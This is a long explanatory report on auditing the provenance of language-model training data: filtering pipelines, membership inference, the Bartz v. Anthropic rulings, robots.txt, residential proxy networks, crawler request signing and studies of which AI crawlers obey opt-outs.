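# Auditing training data provenance when crawlers hide their origin

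## What an audit of training data has to establish

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on trillions of these pieces, most of them from the web. The provenance of that text is the history of which site or archive it came from, who copied it, and on what terms. An auditor of training data tries to reconstruct that history, usually without having built the model. The auditor may be a regulator, an expert in a lawsuit, or an author who suspects that a company used her book. The records are often poor. In most cases, developers provide little documentation of where the web crawls, digitised books and code behind their models came from, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Some operators also hide their activity on purpose. Their crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk, ignore site owners' instructions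 or disguise who is making the request.

### From web page to model

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually detailed recipe for its Olmo 3 models, which gives a sense of the scale of training data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It filtered out spam, adult pages, very short and very long texts, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers and footers, and then trimming repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

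The team selected web pages from that pool by topic and quality and mixed them with academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles. The resulting training corpus, the text on which the model trains, contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), 76 per cent of them from web pages. Those pages came from only 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those in the original snapshots. A publisher who finds a crawler in the site's logs therefore knows very little about whether an article reached a model, although some of the documents removed were duplicates whose text remained in another copy.

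Commercial developers combine many kinds of data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl and other public datasets, commercially licensed data, private datasets from third parties, pages from the company's own crawler, user data, machine-generated text and acquired physical texts.

During training, the developer's software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token which really comes next receives a higher probability. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it: 0 for complete certainty, about −0.7 for a probability of one half, about −4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss on a text is the average of these values with the sign reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for a text of T tokens:

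loss = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t)

A low loss means that the model assigned the text a high probability. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models tend to have a lower loss on text from their training data than on other text. Membership inference, a family of statistical tests that estimate whether a text was in the training data, uses this tendency. But the loss depends only on the words, and the weights hold no record of the page's address, the date of the visit or the crawler's identity unless someone wrote them into the text.

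### Four questions about one text

People who ask "did you train on my work?" often have several questions in mind. Presence is whether a given text was in a model's training data. Source is whether the developer's copy came from the original site, a repost, an archive or a bought dataset. Collection path is who fetched that copy and through which intermediaries. Permission is whether a licence, a legal exception or the absence of an opt-out allowed the use.

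An audit has to define what counts as a text being present in the training data before it can test for it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) ask whether a corpus that lacks a text but contains a near-copy should count as lacking the text. In another of their examples, a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its corpus. The model would still probably assign the real text a higher probability than a version whose hero is named Leo Osborne, because the rest of the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia entries about Harry Potter. A model's familiarity with a work is therefore weaker evidence that it trained on that work than it seems. The audit also has to specify whether it is testing for one article or a whole archive, since a publisher may want to know about either, and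 a test can give a firm answer for the archive while leaving each article in doubt.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors, is the clearest case in which presence, source, collection path and permission were separate questions about the same books. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that Anthropic held Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* in copies from three pirate collections and as a scan of a print copy it had bought. Presence was not in serious dispute, since at least one work by each author had gone through every stage from library to trained model. The collection paths differed, because a co-founder had downloaded the pirated files, while contractors had cut the bought books from their bindings and scanned them. On permission, the judge ruled separately on different uses and copies. Training on the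 books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without consent, and so was scanning the bought ones, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The US Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, notes that buying a book later did not excuse the earlier download.

The authors suing Anthropic proposed two groups of claimants, one of which covered pirated books whether or not Anthropic had trained on them. A claim about collecting a book can therefore go ahead even if the book's presence in the training data is unknown, or if it was never there. The evidence consisted of filenames, library catalogues, internal messages and expert declarations; the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users a copy of their books. Even with such records, a file may be several copies removed from its source. According to the court's *Order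 on Class Certification* (2025), one of the pirate collections was a mirror of an earlier pirate library, so Anthropic's files from that collection were at least two copies removed from the source.

Permission depends on the other three answers and on local law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Getty Images, a picture agency, largely lost its claim in a British case over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. In the European Union, a legal exception lets developers mine text if they have lawful access to the content and the rights holder has not opted out, according to *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025). Nobody can check either condition without knowing which copy the developer used and how the developer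 got it.

Sites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which defines the file, states that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules and that the rules are not a form of access authorization. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. According to *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025), no US statute directly imposes copyright liability for ignoring the file. In the EU, the file can serve as a machine-readable reservation of rights, which takes commercial mining outside the copyright exception for text and data mining. The same crawl may therefore be lawful in one jurisdiction and unlawful in another.

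### One article, four routes

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on its own site. The site's robots.txt forbids AI crawlers, and the newspaper has sold no licence. The article can still end up in a training corpus in at least four ways.

A declared crawler, one that names itself and its operator, may fetch a page despite the publisher's refusal, and the publisher can see this in its server log. An undeclared crawler may instead pose as an ordinary browser and use a residential proxy, a service that relays traffic through home internet connections, so that the log shows a household's address. The two cases differ only in the collection path, since in both the source is the publisher's own site, the publisher has refused, and the article's presence in the corpus depends on the same later filtering. Because the text collected is identical, both paths would produce the same model, and no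 test of the model could tell them apart unless the publisher serves slightly different text to different visitors and can later recognise which version the model learned.

Another complication with the proxy route is that someone other than the developer may operate the disguised crawler. Anthropic's summary includes private datasets from third parties, a common source in the industry, and a company that buys such a dataset may not know first-hand how the seller gathered it.

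With a public web archive, source and path both change, because the archive's crawler visited the site, perhaps years ago, and the developer only downloaded the result. Permission changes too, because the file that the archive's crawler obeyed may differ from the one on the site today. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, point out that Common Crawl respects opt-outs only at the time of the crawl. If the archive saved the article in 2020 and the newspaper added its ban in 2023, the crawler violated no ban when it copied the article. Whether the later ban should bind a developer who trains in 2026 is a legal question that the archive's records cannot settle. For their own experiment, Fan and colleagues applied later bans to earlier copies. From FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus drawn from Common Crawl, they removed every document from sites that barred any of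 a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which amounted to 8 per cent of the tokens.

Their experiment also measures the fourth route, reposting. The researchers searched the corpus for 50-grams, runs of fifty consecutive tokens, that also occurred in pages from nytimes.com. Such matches appeared in 0.354 per cent of documents before the newspaper's own site was removed and in 0.267 per cent afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. The researchers checked the remaining matches by hand and found that many were republished content. A run of fifty tokens can also be a long quotation, so the figure doesn't count whole articles, but it does show that blocking a publisher's own site leaves much of its text in circulation.

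For the newspaper in the example, a repost changes the source to a site whose robots.txt may allow every crawler, and the path by which the article was collected may be in order. Permission is still unclear, because the reposting site probably had no right to license the article and the publisher's robots.txt governs only the publisher's site. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) observes that rights holders cannot opt out every place where a work appears. Deduplication can then remove the original from the records. The Olmo 3 team kept the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, so a repost crawled after the original would replace it. An auditor who searched the corpus for the newspaper's web address would find nothing, even though the article's text was there under a different address.

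### Who asks, and what they can reach

Four kinds of auditor recur in disputes over training data. Regulators check compliance with disclosure and copyright rules. Court experts give evidence, often for one side, and can examine the material the court orders the parties to hand over. Rights holders want to know whether their own works were used. Outside researchers want to know how a model was made and usually have no legal claim on the developer.

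What auditors can establish depends on what they can access. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe the usual access of each kind of auditor. Internal teams see everything, including datasets and training pipelines. Regulators see documents, logs and sometimes more, and outside researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) assigns regulators less access. Its typical investigator limited to inputs and outputs is an external regulator who arrives after the event and needs the model owner's cooperation to see more. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes a regulator's formal powers and the second describes the access it has when a case opens. The lower estimate is closer for evaluators in general. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal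 for outside audits of the leading AI companies, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer as of December 2025.

Developers have reasons to restrict outsiders' access to their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite trade secrets and privacy, and add that even ordinary access lets outsiders extract training data or copy a model's abilities. They rank access by depth, from the text of a model's replies to the probabilities of its words to its internal layers. In their experiments on three other auditing tasks, deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who falsifies a model's answers, but it mattered less than extra data and computing power for estimating unfairness between groups.

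A provenance audit can also use the developer's documents and the training data, which are not on that ladder. An auditor may have either without seeing the weights. The comparison of levels below assumes, generously, that whatever the developer hands over is genuine and complete.

| What the auditor can reach | Presence | Source | Collection path | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers only | Sometimes, if the model reproduces a long passage or a planted string | Only if the copies differ in wording | No | No |
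| Token probabilities | Statistical evidence from the loss | Only if the copies differ in wording | No | No |
| Weights | The same evidence, with unlimited private testing | Only if the copies differ in wording | No | No |
| Documents: crawl logs, contracts, dataset records | As far as the records go | Yes, if they identify the copy | Yes, if they cover the actual fetch | Licences and opt-out records, which a court must still interpret |
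| The training data itself | Yes, by searching it | Yes, if web addresses are still attached | At most an address and a date, which do not identify the fetcher | In part, by checking addresses against old robots.txt files |

Model weights don't reveal how the training data was collected, so an auditor with complete access to the model but none to the paperwork can't answer that question any better than a member of the public. Even full openness about training doesn't answer it. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a small model with its whole pretraining dataset and software that lets anyone replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. If enough volunteers check enough steps, they can establish that the declared data, and no other, produced the model. But the replay starts from a finished dataset, so it can't show how the pages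 were fetched.

Auditors thus have to rely mainly on documents to establish how training data was collected, and the developer holds most of them. In the *Bartz* case, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its training mixes and later took it back. The judge held the gaps in the record against Anthropic because the company had to prove fair use. Missing documents don't help a claimant in this way when the claimant bears the burden of proof. If a crawler's operator used false names and household IP addresses, the publisher's own logs are misleading too, and if a data seller did the crawling, the developer's files may contain no record of it. It is still an open question what a regulator, court expert or rights holder can verify when someone has deliberately hidden how the data was collected.

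## How websites identify crawlers and how proxies hide them

The server log is a publisher's own record of how its pages were collected. For each request, it lists the time, the page, the visitor's IP address (the number to which the server sends its reply) and the user-agent, a short text the visiting software sends to identify itself. Many sites also hire a protection service that inspects visitors more closely before letting them in. Both the log and these inspections describe the machine that connects to the site, which may not belong to whoever wants the text.

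### What a site sees in one request

The user-agent is weak evidence of a visitor's identity because the visitor writes it, so an undeclared crawler can pass for an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard, note that anyone can also pose as a known crawler by copying its name. A browser's name is not always deceptive, since some honest programs run on Chromium, the software underneath Google's browser, and say so to make pages display properly.

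An IP address is harder to fake, because a visitor that gave a false one would not receive the page. Public registers show which network announces the address, such as a cloud company, a university or a home internet provider. Services that protect websites slow down or block requests from known cloud addresses, according to *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node* (buchodi, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Include Security. A request from a home provider's address looks like it comes from an ordinary reader.

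Websites can also examine the connection itself. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it first lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs produce different lists. A page can also run a small script that reports the visitor's screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. Security companies call this combination of traits a fingerprint. If the user-agent names a common browser but the fingerprint doesn't match, the user-agent is probably false. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, relied partly on such signals when it accused the AI search company Perplexity of undeclared crawling in 2025. A fingerprint can link requests made by the same software, but it doesn't name the operator.

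Sites can also identify crawlers by their timing. A visitor that opens four hundred articles in a minute, or works through an archive at exact intervals, is not a human reader. But sites usually measure speed per address, so an operator with enough addresses can stay slow on each of them. Qurium (2026), the non-profit that hosts the site of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, reported that in May 2026 a scraper hit the site from about 1.35 million addresses in more than 7,300 networks, an average of fewer than 200 addresses per network. Blocking any one network would have stopped almost none of the traffic and would have shut out that network's real readers.

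### How a site confirms a declared crawler

When a visitor claims to be a well-known company's crawler, the simplest check is to compare its IP address with a list the company publishes. A site can also do a reverse lookup in the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses. It finds the name assigned to the address, checks that the name falls under the company's domain, and then looks up the name to see whether it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can give it any name, but only the domain's owner can make that name point to the address.

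IP address checks work better for large companies than for small ones. A small operator usually rents machines from a cloud company, which publishes the address range as its own. The operator then republishes part of that range, but Meunier and Major observe that little connects its list to the firm renting the machines. Buying a dedicated range is expensive, and the addresses may have a bad reputation because of earlier owners.

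Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, propose cryptographic request signing instead. The crawler's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The crawler signs parts of each request with the private key and sends the signature along with its start and expiry times and the public key's web address. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can log, limit or block requests by that web address, as it now does by IP address. The crawler can change machines or replace its keys without losing its identity.

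The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the proposal. The September 2026 text is still a draft, but companies have started to use the method. The explainer *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent, that Google is experimenting with signing, and that Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and the hosting company Vercel already verify signatures.

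A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that web address signed the message. According to the draft, the signature does not establish who runs the crawler, whether the crawler is benign or whether it is authorized. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another. The protocol, in the draft's words, "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests."

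Address lists, reverse lookups and signatures all check a visitor's claim to be a particular crawler. They catch impostors posing as well-known crawlers, whose operators could otherwise be blamed for someone else's scraping. They don't help when a visitor claims to be an ordinary browser. Meunier and Major similarly conclude that a site learns nothing from an unsigned request about whether the sender is automated, human or evasive.

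Signing would still improve an auditor's evidence about crawlers that do identify themselves. A developer can dispute a log line because it is text on the publisher's own disk, but the publisher could not have forged a signature. The minimum signature in the draft covers only the name of the site and the location of the key. It would show that the crawler's operator signed a request to the newspaper within a certain period, ideally no longer than a day, but not which article the crawler requested. Anyone who observed the signature could also reuse it at the same site until it expired. The draft lets operators include the page's path, which would mostly fix this, but does not require it. The publisher would also have to store the signature, which ordinary logs usually omit, and a copy of the public key, since operators remove old keys.

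### How a residential proxy breaks the trail

Proxy companies usually get home connections by paying app makers to include a ready-made component, called a software development kit (SDK), in a game, screensaver or streaming app. Once the app is on a television, the SDK contacts the proxy company's servers, registers the device and waits for instructions. Televisions suit this purpose because, as buchodi points out, they stay plugged in, have fast connections and rarely get much attention from their owners.

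When a customer of the proxy company then requests a newspaper article, the request goes to the company's servers, which choose a device. Sutter (2026) examined SDK samples for the security firm Spur in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies*. In those samples, the server sends the television the address to contact, the television opens a connection there, and later messages supply the data to pass along. The article returns from the newspaper through the television and the proxy company to the customer. The television is the exit connection, the last machine before the site, so the newspaper's log records its household's IP address.

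The television only relays data, so some fingerprints describe the customer's software instead of the television. A site may notice the mismatch and suspect a proxy, but it still won't know which proxy company is involved or who the customer is.

| Party | What it is in a position to record | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Time, page, household address, network, fingerprints | The proxy company and its customer |
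| Home internet provider | Which subscriber had the address at that time | On whose behalf the device made the request |
| Proxy company | Which account sent the request, and through which device | The final customer, if the account belongs to a reseller; what happened to the text |
| Reseller | Its customer's account and payments | What happened to the text |
| Final customer | Which pages it ordered and what it did with them | Which household relayed each request |

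The proxy company may not keep such logs, or may keep them only briefly. The site itself has only the information in the first row. Even a court order to the internet provider would identify only the family whose television relayed the request.

Investigators have made more progress by starting with the household devices that relay the traffic. After the attack on the journalists' site, Qurium examined streaming apps that contained a proxy component called Popa and traced their connections to the servers that controlled them. Some of those servers had links to NetNut, a proxy company owned by the Israeli firm Alarum Technologies. A NetNut co-founder had registered a company that promoted an early version of Popa, and Popa also turned up in a consumer privacy app from another Alarum business. Qurium wrote that no single piece of this evidence would be enough, but that together the pieces strongly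 suggested a close relationship.

Synthient, a company that tracks proxies, concluded that devices running Popa were forwarding traffic from NetNut's customers, according to Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026). In the same article, Alarum called the reports inaccurate and rejected the word botnet, which means a network of hijacked devices. The co-founder said that his old company had sold the software years earlier and that its developer could not control what buyers did with it. Even if Synthient is right, its finding identifies only the proxy company. It does not show which customer ordered the scraping or whether any of the journalists' text reached an AI developer.

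Resale makes that last step harder. *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Google believes many popular proxy brands resell NetNut's network under their own names. The company that controls the television may then know only the reseller, who knows the buyer. A household IP address doesn't reliably point to one proxy company either. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, tracked 26 million home IP addresses for 30 days and found nearly half of them at more than one provider.

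### How large the networks are, and who agreed to them

Spur scanned 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions in 2026 and found proxy software in 2,058, about a third. It was in more than 42 per cent of the LG apps and more than a quarter of the Samsung apps, according to Krebs on Security's *LG to Ban Residential Proxies from Smart TV Apps* (2026). Spur sells tools that detect proxies, so it has an interest in the problem, but anyone could repeat a scan of public apps. Bright Data was the most common proxy company. Spur traced 367 of the apps to publishers using Bright Data's name, and Sutter suspects that some of these simple games exist mainly to run the proxy software.

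Estimates of the size of proxy networks differ enormously because they count different things. Bright Data has advertised both more than 150 million and more than 400 million addresses. Corrons and Rubín (2026), in *Your IP, Their Traffic*, counted active users on Windows computers protected by their employer, the security company Gen. They found about 1.47 million for Bright Data, 664,000 for Hola and 474,000 for NetNut. Those are also vendor figures, and they leave out phones, televisions and proxy software hidden inside other apps. The Digital Citizens Alliance estimates that proxy services use at least 20 million US connections. Home internet providers often reassign addresses, so counting every address a company has ever used gives a much larger number than counting running machines.

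The number of available devices also changes quickly. On 2 July 2026 the FBI and several companies seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, whose network drew on at least two million compromised devices, according to Krebs on Security. Google (2026) disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control devices. *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that LG then announced it would suspend television apps that kept proxy software, and that Samsung blocked new ones and began removing old ones. These measures may not shrink the market for long. After Google disrupted another network, IPIDEA, in January, it observed the operator buying capacity from competitors and reselling it.

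The proxy companies say that people agree to take part, which is partly true for Bright Data. In the television version of Pac-Man, players can choose between watching advertisements and lending their connection. The consent screen of another app, Petflix, mentions approved business uses and says that Bright Data will use the device "occasionally". But the software's published settings allow 200 gigabytes a month by default, and Sutter found that all three consent prompts he compared let the proxy keep running after the user closes the app. Gen's survey suggests that few people understand such a screen, since only 8.8 per cent of its US respondents could correctly say how residential proxies work.

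Consent looks much weaker in the Popa network. Qurium's *The uncomfortable truth behind 10 million Popa proxy requests* describes a test of several streaming apps. Most showed no meaningful request for consent, and none named the proxy company that would benefit. Alarum says NetNut puts significant emphasis on notice and consent, checks its customers and monitors for misuse.

A household can agree to share its internet connection, but it can't grant rights to a newspaper's articles, so its consent doesn't settle whether a crawler may use the text. Bright Data and the other proxy companies in Spur's report all also say that they check who their customers are and what they want the service for. If that is true, they have records that an auditor could use to identify the party behind a disguised crawl, at least when no reseller is involved.

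This party may not usually be an AI company. Qurium let its test devices relay traffic for a few days and recorded more than 10 million requests. Advertising fraud, bulk account registration, ticket scalping and spam accounted for much of the traffic, and the busiest destinations were not public information sites. The sample comes from one network, however, and a scraping job aimed at a few sites could easily have missed Qurium's devices. Experts cited by Krebs on Security (2025) tied a glut of proxies to large-scale data collection for AI projects, which is compatible with Qurium's findings. A household address behind a suspicious request is at most evidence of a proxy, and proxies have many kinds of customers.

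### When the developer never visits the site

A developer can get text collected through proxies without renting any. Scraping firms sell finished data, or a service in which the customer submits a web address and receives the page's contents, while the firm decides how to fetch the page and which connection to use. Proxyway's *Web Scraping API Report 2025* (2025), from a trade site that earns commissions from proxy sellers, tested several of these services. Four of them (Zyte, Decodo, Oxylabs and ScrapingBee) succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time, but nearly half of the services failed on the hardest sites.

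In October 2026 all of those four except Zyte became part of a group called Source, which consists of Oxylabs, Decodo, Webshare, ScrapingBee and Honeygain, according to Proxyway. *Five of the web's biggest data-scraping brands* (Amir, 2026) puts the group's value at $3.6 billion and reports its claim that AI agents have quadrupled demand. The valuation dates from July, when Oxylabs raised $130 million from Warburg Pincus, according to *Oxylabs raises $130M from Warburg Pincus at $3.6bn* (Dina, 2026). Oxylabs also reported $350 million in annual recurring revenue and more than 350,000 customer teams, figures that AI Engineer's *How Web Data Infrastructure Powers the Next Generation of AI* repeats.

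One group now includes Honeygain, which pays people for their spare bandwidth, Oxylabs, which sells proxies, and ScrapingBee, which sells scraping as a service. It can therefore fetch a page through a household connection and deliver the finished text. This could help an auditor, because a single company may hold records that used to be spread across several. However, a large share of the evidence then depends on how long one private company keeps its logs.

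Suppose a developer buys a newspaper's articles from such a firm. The newspaper's log shows household IP addresses, and the developer's files show a contract, an invoice and a delivery of text. The developer can truthfully say that its own crawler obeys robots.txt, because that crawler never visited the newspaper's site. To trace how the articles were collected, an auditor also needs the seller's records. Request signing could in principle close part of this gap. The draft allows several parties to sign one request, so a scraping firm and its client could both appear in the newspaper's log. But nothing obliges them to sign, and under the draft the second signature isn't proof of authorization or delegation.

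Scraping firms can also obtain a publisher's text even more indirectly, through search results. Most publishers want search engines to visit, so they admit those crawlers and can verify them by the methods above. A scraping firm can then copy titles and extracts from the search engine's results pages and sell them to a developer. The publisher's log shows only a verified visit by the search crawler, and any evidence of the scraping is with the search engine. Because extracts are short, this route probably matters more for AI systems that look up current information than for building a training corpus, but results collected over years could serve both purposes.

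### Should crawlers have to identify themselves?

Publishers have a clear case for compulsory identification. Crawlers that identify themselves are at a disadvantage because they are easy to block, while those that hide behind household connections often get in. Crawling also burdens sites, especially a small organisation that has to serve over a million addresses at once. Meunier and Major list rules requiring transparency from automated systems among the reasons for their protocol. While signing is voluntary, a site can't infer anything about the sender from an unsigned request. If the law required automated visitors to sign, an unsigned crawl would be a breach once someone had shown that it was automated, and the publisher would no longer have to prove an intent to deceive.

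The strongest opposition to cryptographic identity for bots comes from groups that want the web to stay open to everyone's software. In *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that journalists, researchers and watchdogs use automated access to report news, find security flaws and investigate discrimination. The Internet Archive uses it to preserve old versions of websites, and comparison sites use it to find consumers better prices. Noble accepts that AI bots can overload sites and that protecting sites from them is a good aim, but she fears that cryptographic identity would let site owners admit only approved bots, exclude critics and competitors, and charge the rest for licences. She also opposes a second IETF project, which would let publishers state in robots.txt whether AI companies may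 use their pages, partly because such statements could become legally binding in some countries.

Anonymity has practical value in some of these cases, because a company under investigation would recognise a journalist's signed crawler and could show it different pages. Commercial scraping services also work with investigators. Oxylabs, for example, has announced a partnership with Bellingcat, which investigates wars and crimes using public sources. Feisty Duck's *The Threat of Residential Proxies* describes users of these networks as ranging from entirely legitimate to criminal, and suggests that payments from bots might ease the conflict over scraping. Noble's objection applies to payments too, since archives and small research teams often can't pay.

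The signing draft leaves crawlers free not to sign and says that it gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. It offers no way for a crawler to prove that it belongs to, say, an accredited archive without revealing which one. Noble worries about what site owners and protection services will do once signatures are common, which the draft doesn't control. If a few large protection services began to block unsigned software by default, signing would become compulsory in practice, even without a law.

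A narrower rule would cover only AI developers and their data suppliers, rather than every automated visitor. They would have to record who fetched each dataset, through which services and under what instructions, and show those records to a regulator or court. A reporter's scraper could stay anonymous. The rule would be weakest where resellers and foreign suppliers are involved, because a developer can only pass on what its suppliers chose to record.

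## What the evidence of crawler evasion shows

A publisher who finds an unwelcome crawler in the server log usually wants to know whether an AI company trained a model on the page. Most published evidence instead concerns which crawlers fetch pages that site owners have asked them to leave alone, and which ones disguise themselves to do it. Academics have run experiments on their own websites, companies that sell bot protection have published traffic counts, and Reddit has taken its findings to court.

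AI companies fetch pages for different purposes. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collects text in bulk for future models. A search crawler, such as OAI-SearchBot, builds an index that a chatbot can search. A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, loads a page when a user's question seems to need it. Text retrieved through search or by a user-triggered fetcher goes into the model's input for one answer and doesn't change the weights.

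### Which declared crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied about 3.9 million requests, most from February and March 2025, to 36 websites run by their university. They also ran an experiment on one busy site, which served four versions of robots.txt in turn, each for two weeks. The original version disallowed only a few addresses, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third allowed only one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The two strictest versions exempted eight crawlers, most of them from search engines.

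The researchers scored each crawler by the share of its activity that complied with the rules. Weighted by traffic, the scores averaged 62 per cent for the 30-second delay, 31 per cent for the single-directory rule and 26 per cent for the full ban. The 62 per cent overstates how much the crawlers obeyed the delay rule, because many of them already left 30 seconds between pages before the site introduced it. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt counted as compliant, so a crawler could raise its score by rereading the file often.

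Companies differ widely, which the averages don't show. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller but longer test. They set up two websites that banned AI crawlers, one with a general rule and one with a rule naming each crawler, and monitored visits for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed the ban.

| Crawler | Main purpose | Score under the full ban (Kim and colleagues) | Obeyed a full ban (Liu and colleagues) |
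|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% | Yes |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 3% | No, though it read the file |
| Amazonbot | AI search | 100% | Yes |
| Applebot | AI search | 4% | Yes |
| PerplexityBot | AI search | 20% | Did not visit |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | A user's question | 100% | Yes when the researchers triggered it; it also came once unprompted without reading the file |

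The studies disagree most about Applebot, possibly because of the university's robots.txt file. The file exempted Googlebot by name but left Applebot under the general ban, and some crawlers follow Googlebot's rules when a file doesn't mention them. The test sites of Liu and colleagues had no such exemption.

A crawler can also break a new rule because it hasn't reread robots.txt since the rule was added. On three other university sites, fewer than 40 per cent of AI search crawlers and AI assistants reread the file within a week, so a two-week experiment probably counts some crawlers as disobeying a rule they hadn't yet fetched. An auditor can check individual cases in the server log, which also records when a crawler last fetched the file.

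Crawlers using false names explain little of the disobedience. Kim and colleagues looked for well-known crawler names on unexpected networks and found 18 possible cases of impersonation, most involving a handful of requests. Only 33 of 9,103 visits under Googlebot's name looked suspicious. The university already filters out many impostors, so less protected sites may see more.

Small companies that build on the big chatbots were much worse at respecting robots.txt than the chatbots' owners. Liu and colleagues tested 23 crawlers run by the makers of apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one read and obeyed it.

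Neither experiment can measure undeclared crawlers, because both identify visitors mainly by the names they give. In the university's logs, known bots made about 318,000 of 762,000 visits. The rest came from people, obscure software and bots posing as people, in unknown proportions.

### What a missing ban means

A site owner who has not banned crawlers in robots.txt has not necessarily agreed to crawling. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online and found that 59 per cent had never heard of the file. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it, though many would be unable to. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, more than three quarters of which ran on one of eight hosting services. Only one service, the paid version of Wix, let artists edit robots.txt directly, and none of its artists in the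 sample had done so. Squarespace offered a button that bans AI crawlers, but only 17 per cent of its artists had used it.

Other sites refuse crawlers without banning them in robots.txt. About 14 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites turned away requests that used the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and only 2 per cent of those sites also banned those crawlers in robots.txt. An auditor who reconstructs permission from archived robots.txt files would miss nearly all of these refusals.

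Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search indexing and AI training. A site that wants to stay in search but out of training has to add a robots.txt rule for Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended, though no crawler visits under either name. The rule governs what the company does with a page after fetching it, so a violation would not appear in the publisher's server logs.

Site owners also have reasons to lift their bans. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them after their owners signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Blocking can also reduce traffic. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, cites a Rutgers and Wharton study in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A site without a ban today may therefore have had one when a crawler visited.

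### Fetching on a user's behalf

TollBit counts how often AI bots request pages disallowed by robots.txt across its network of publisher sites. It sells those publishers a paywall for bots and AI companies licensed access, so high numbers help its business. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier level. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that TollBit's average for late 2025 was around 30 per cent, and as much as 42 per cent for ChatGPT-User.

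PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026 about 15 per cent of the user-triggered AI fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached addresses that the sites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot, which belongs to the search company You.com, each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them. The drop from 30 to 15 per cent doesn't show that bots are behaving better, because the later figure covers only one kind of bot in one region. A newer bot may also have a low count only because few sites have banned it yet.

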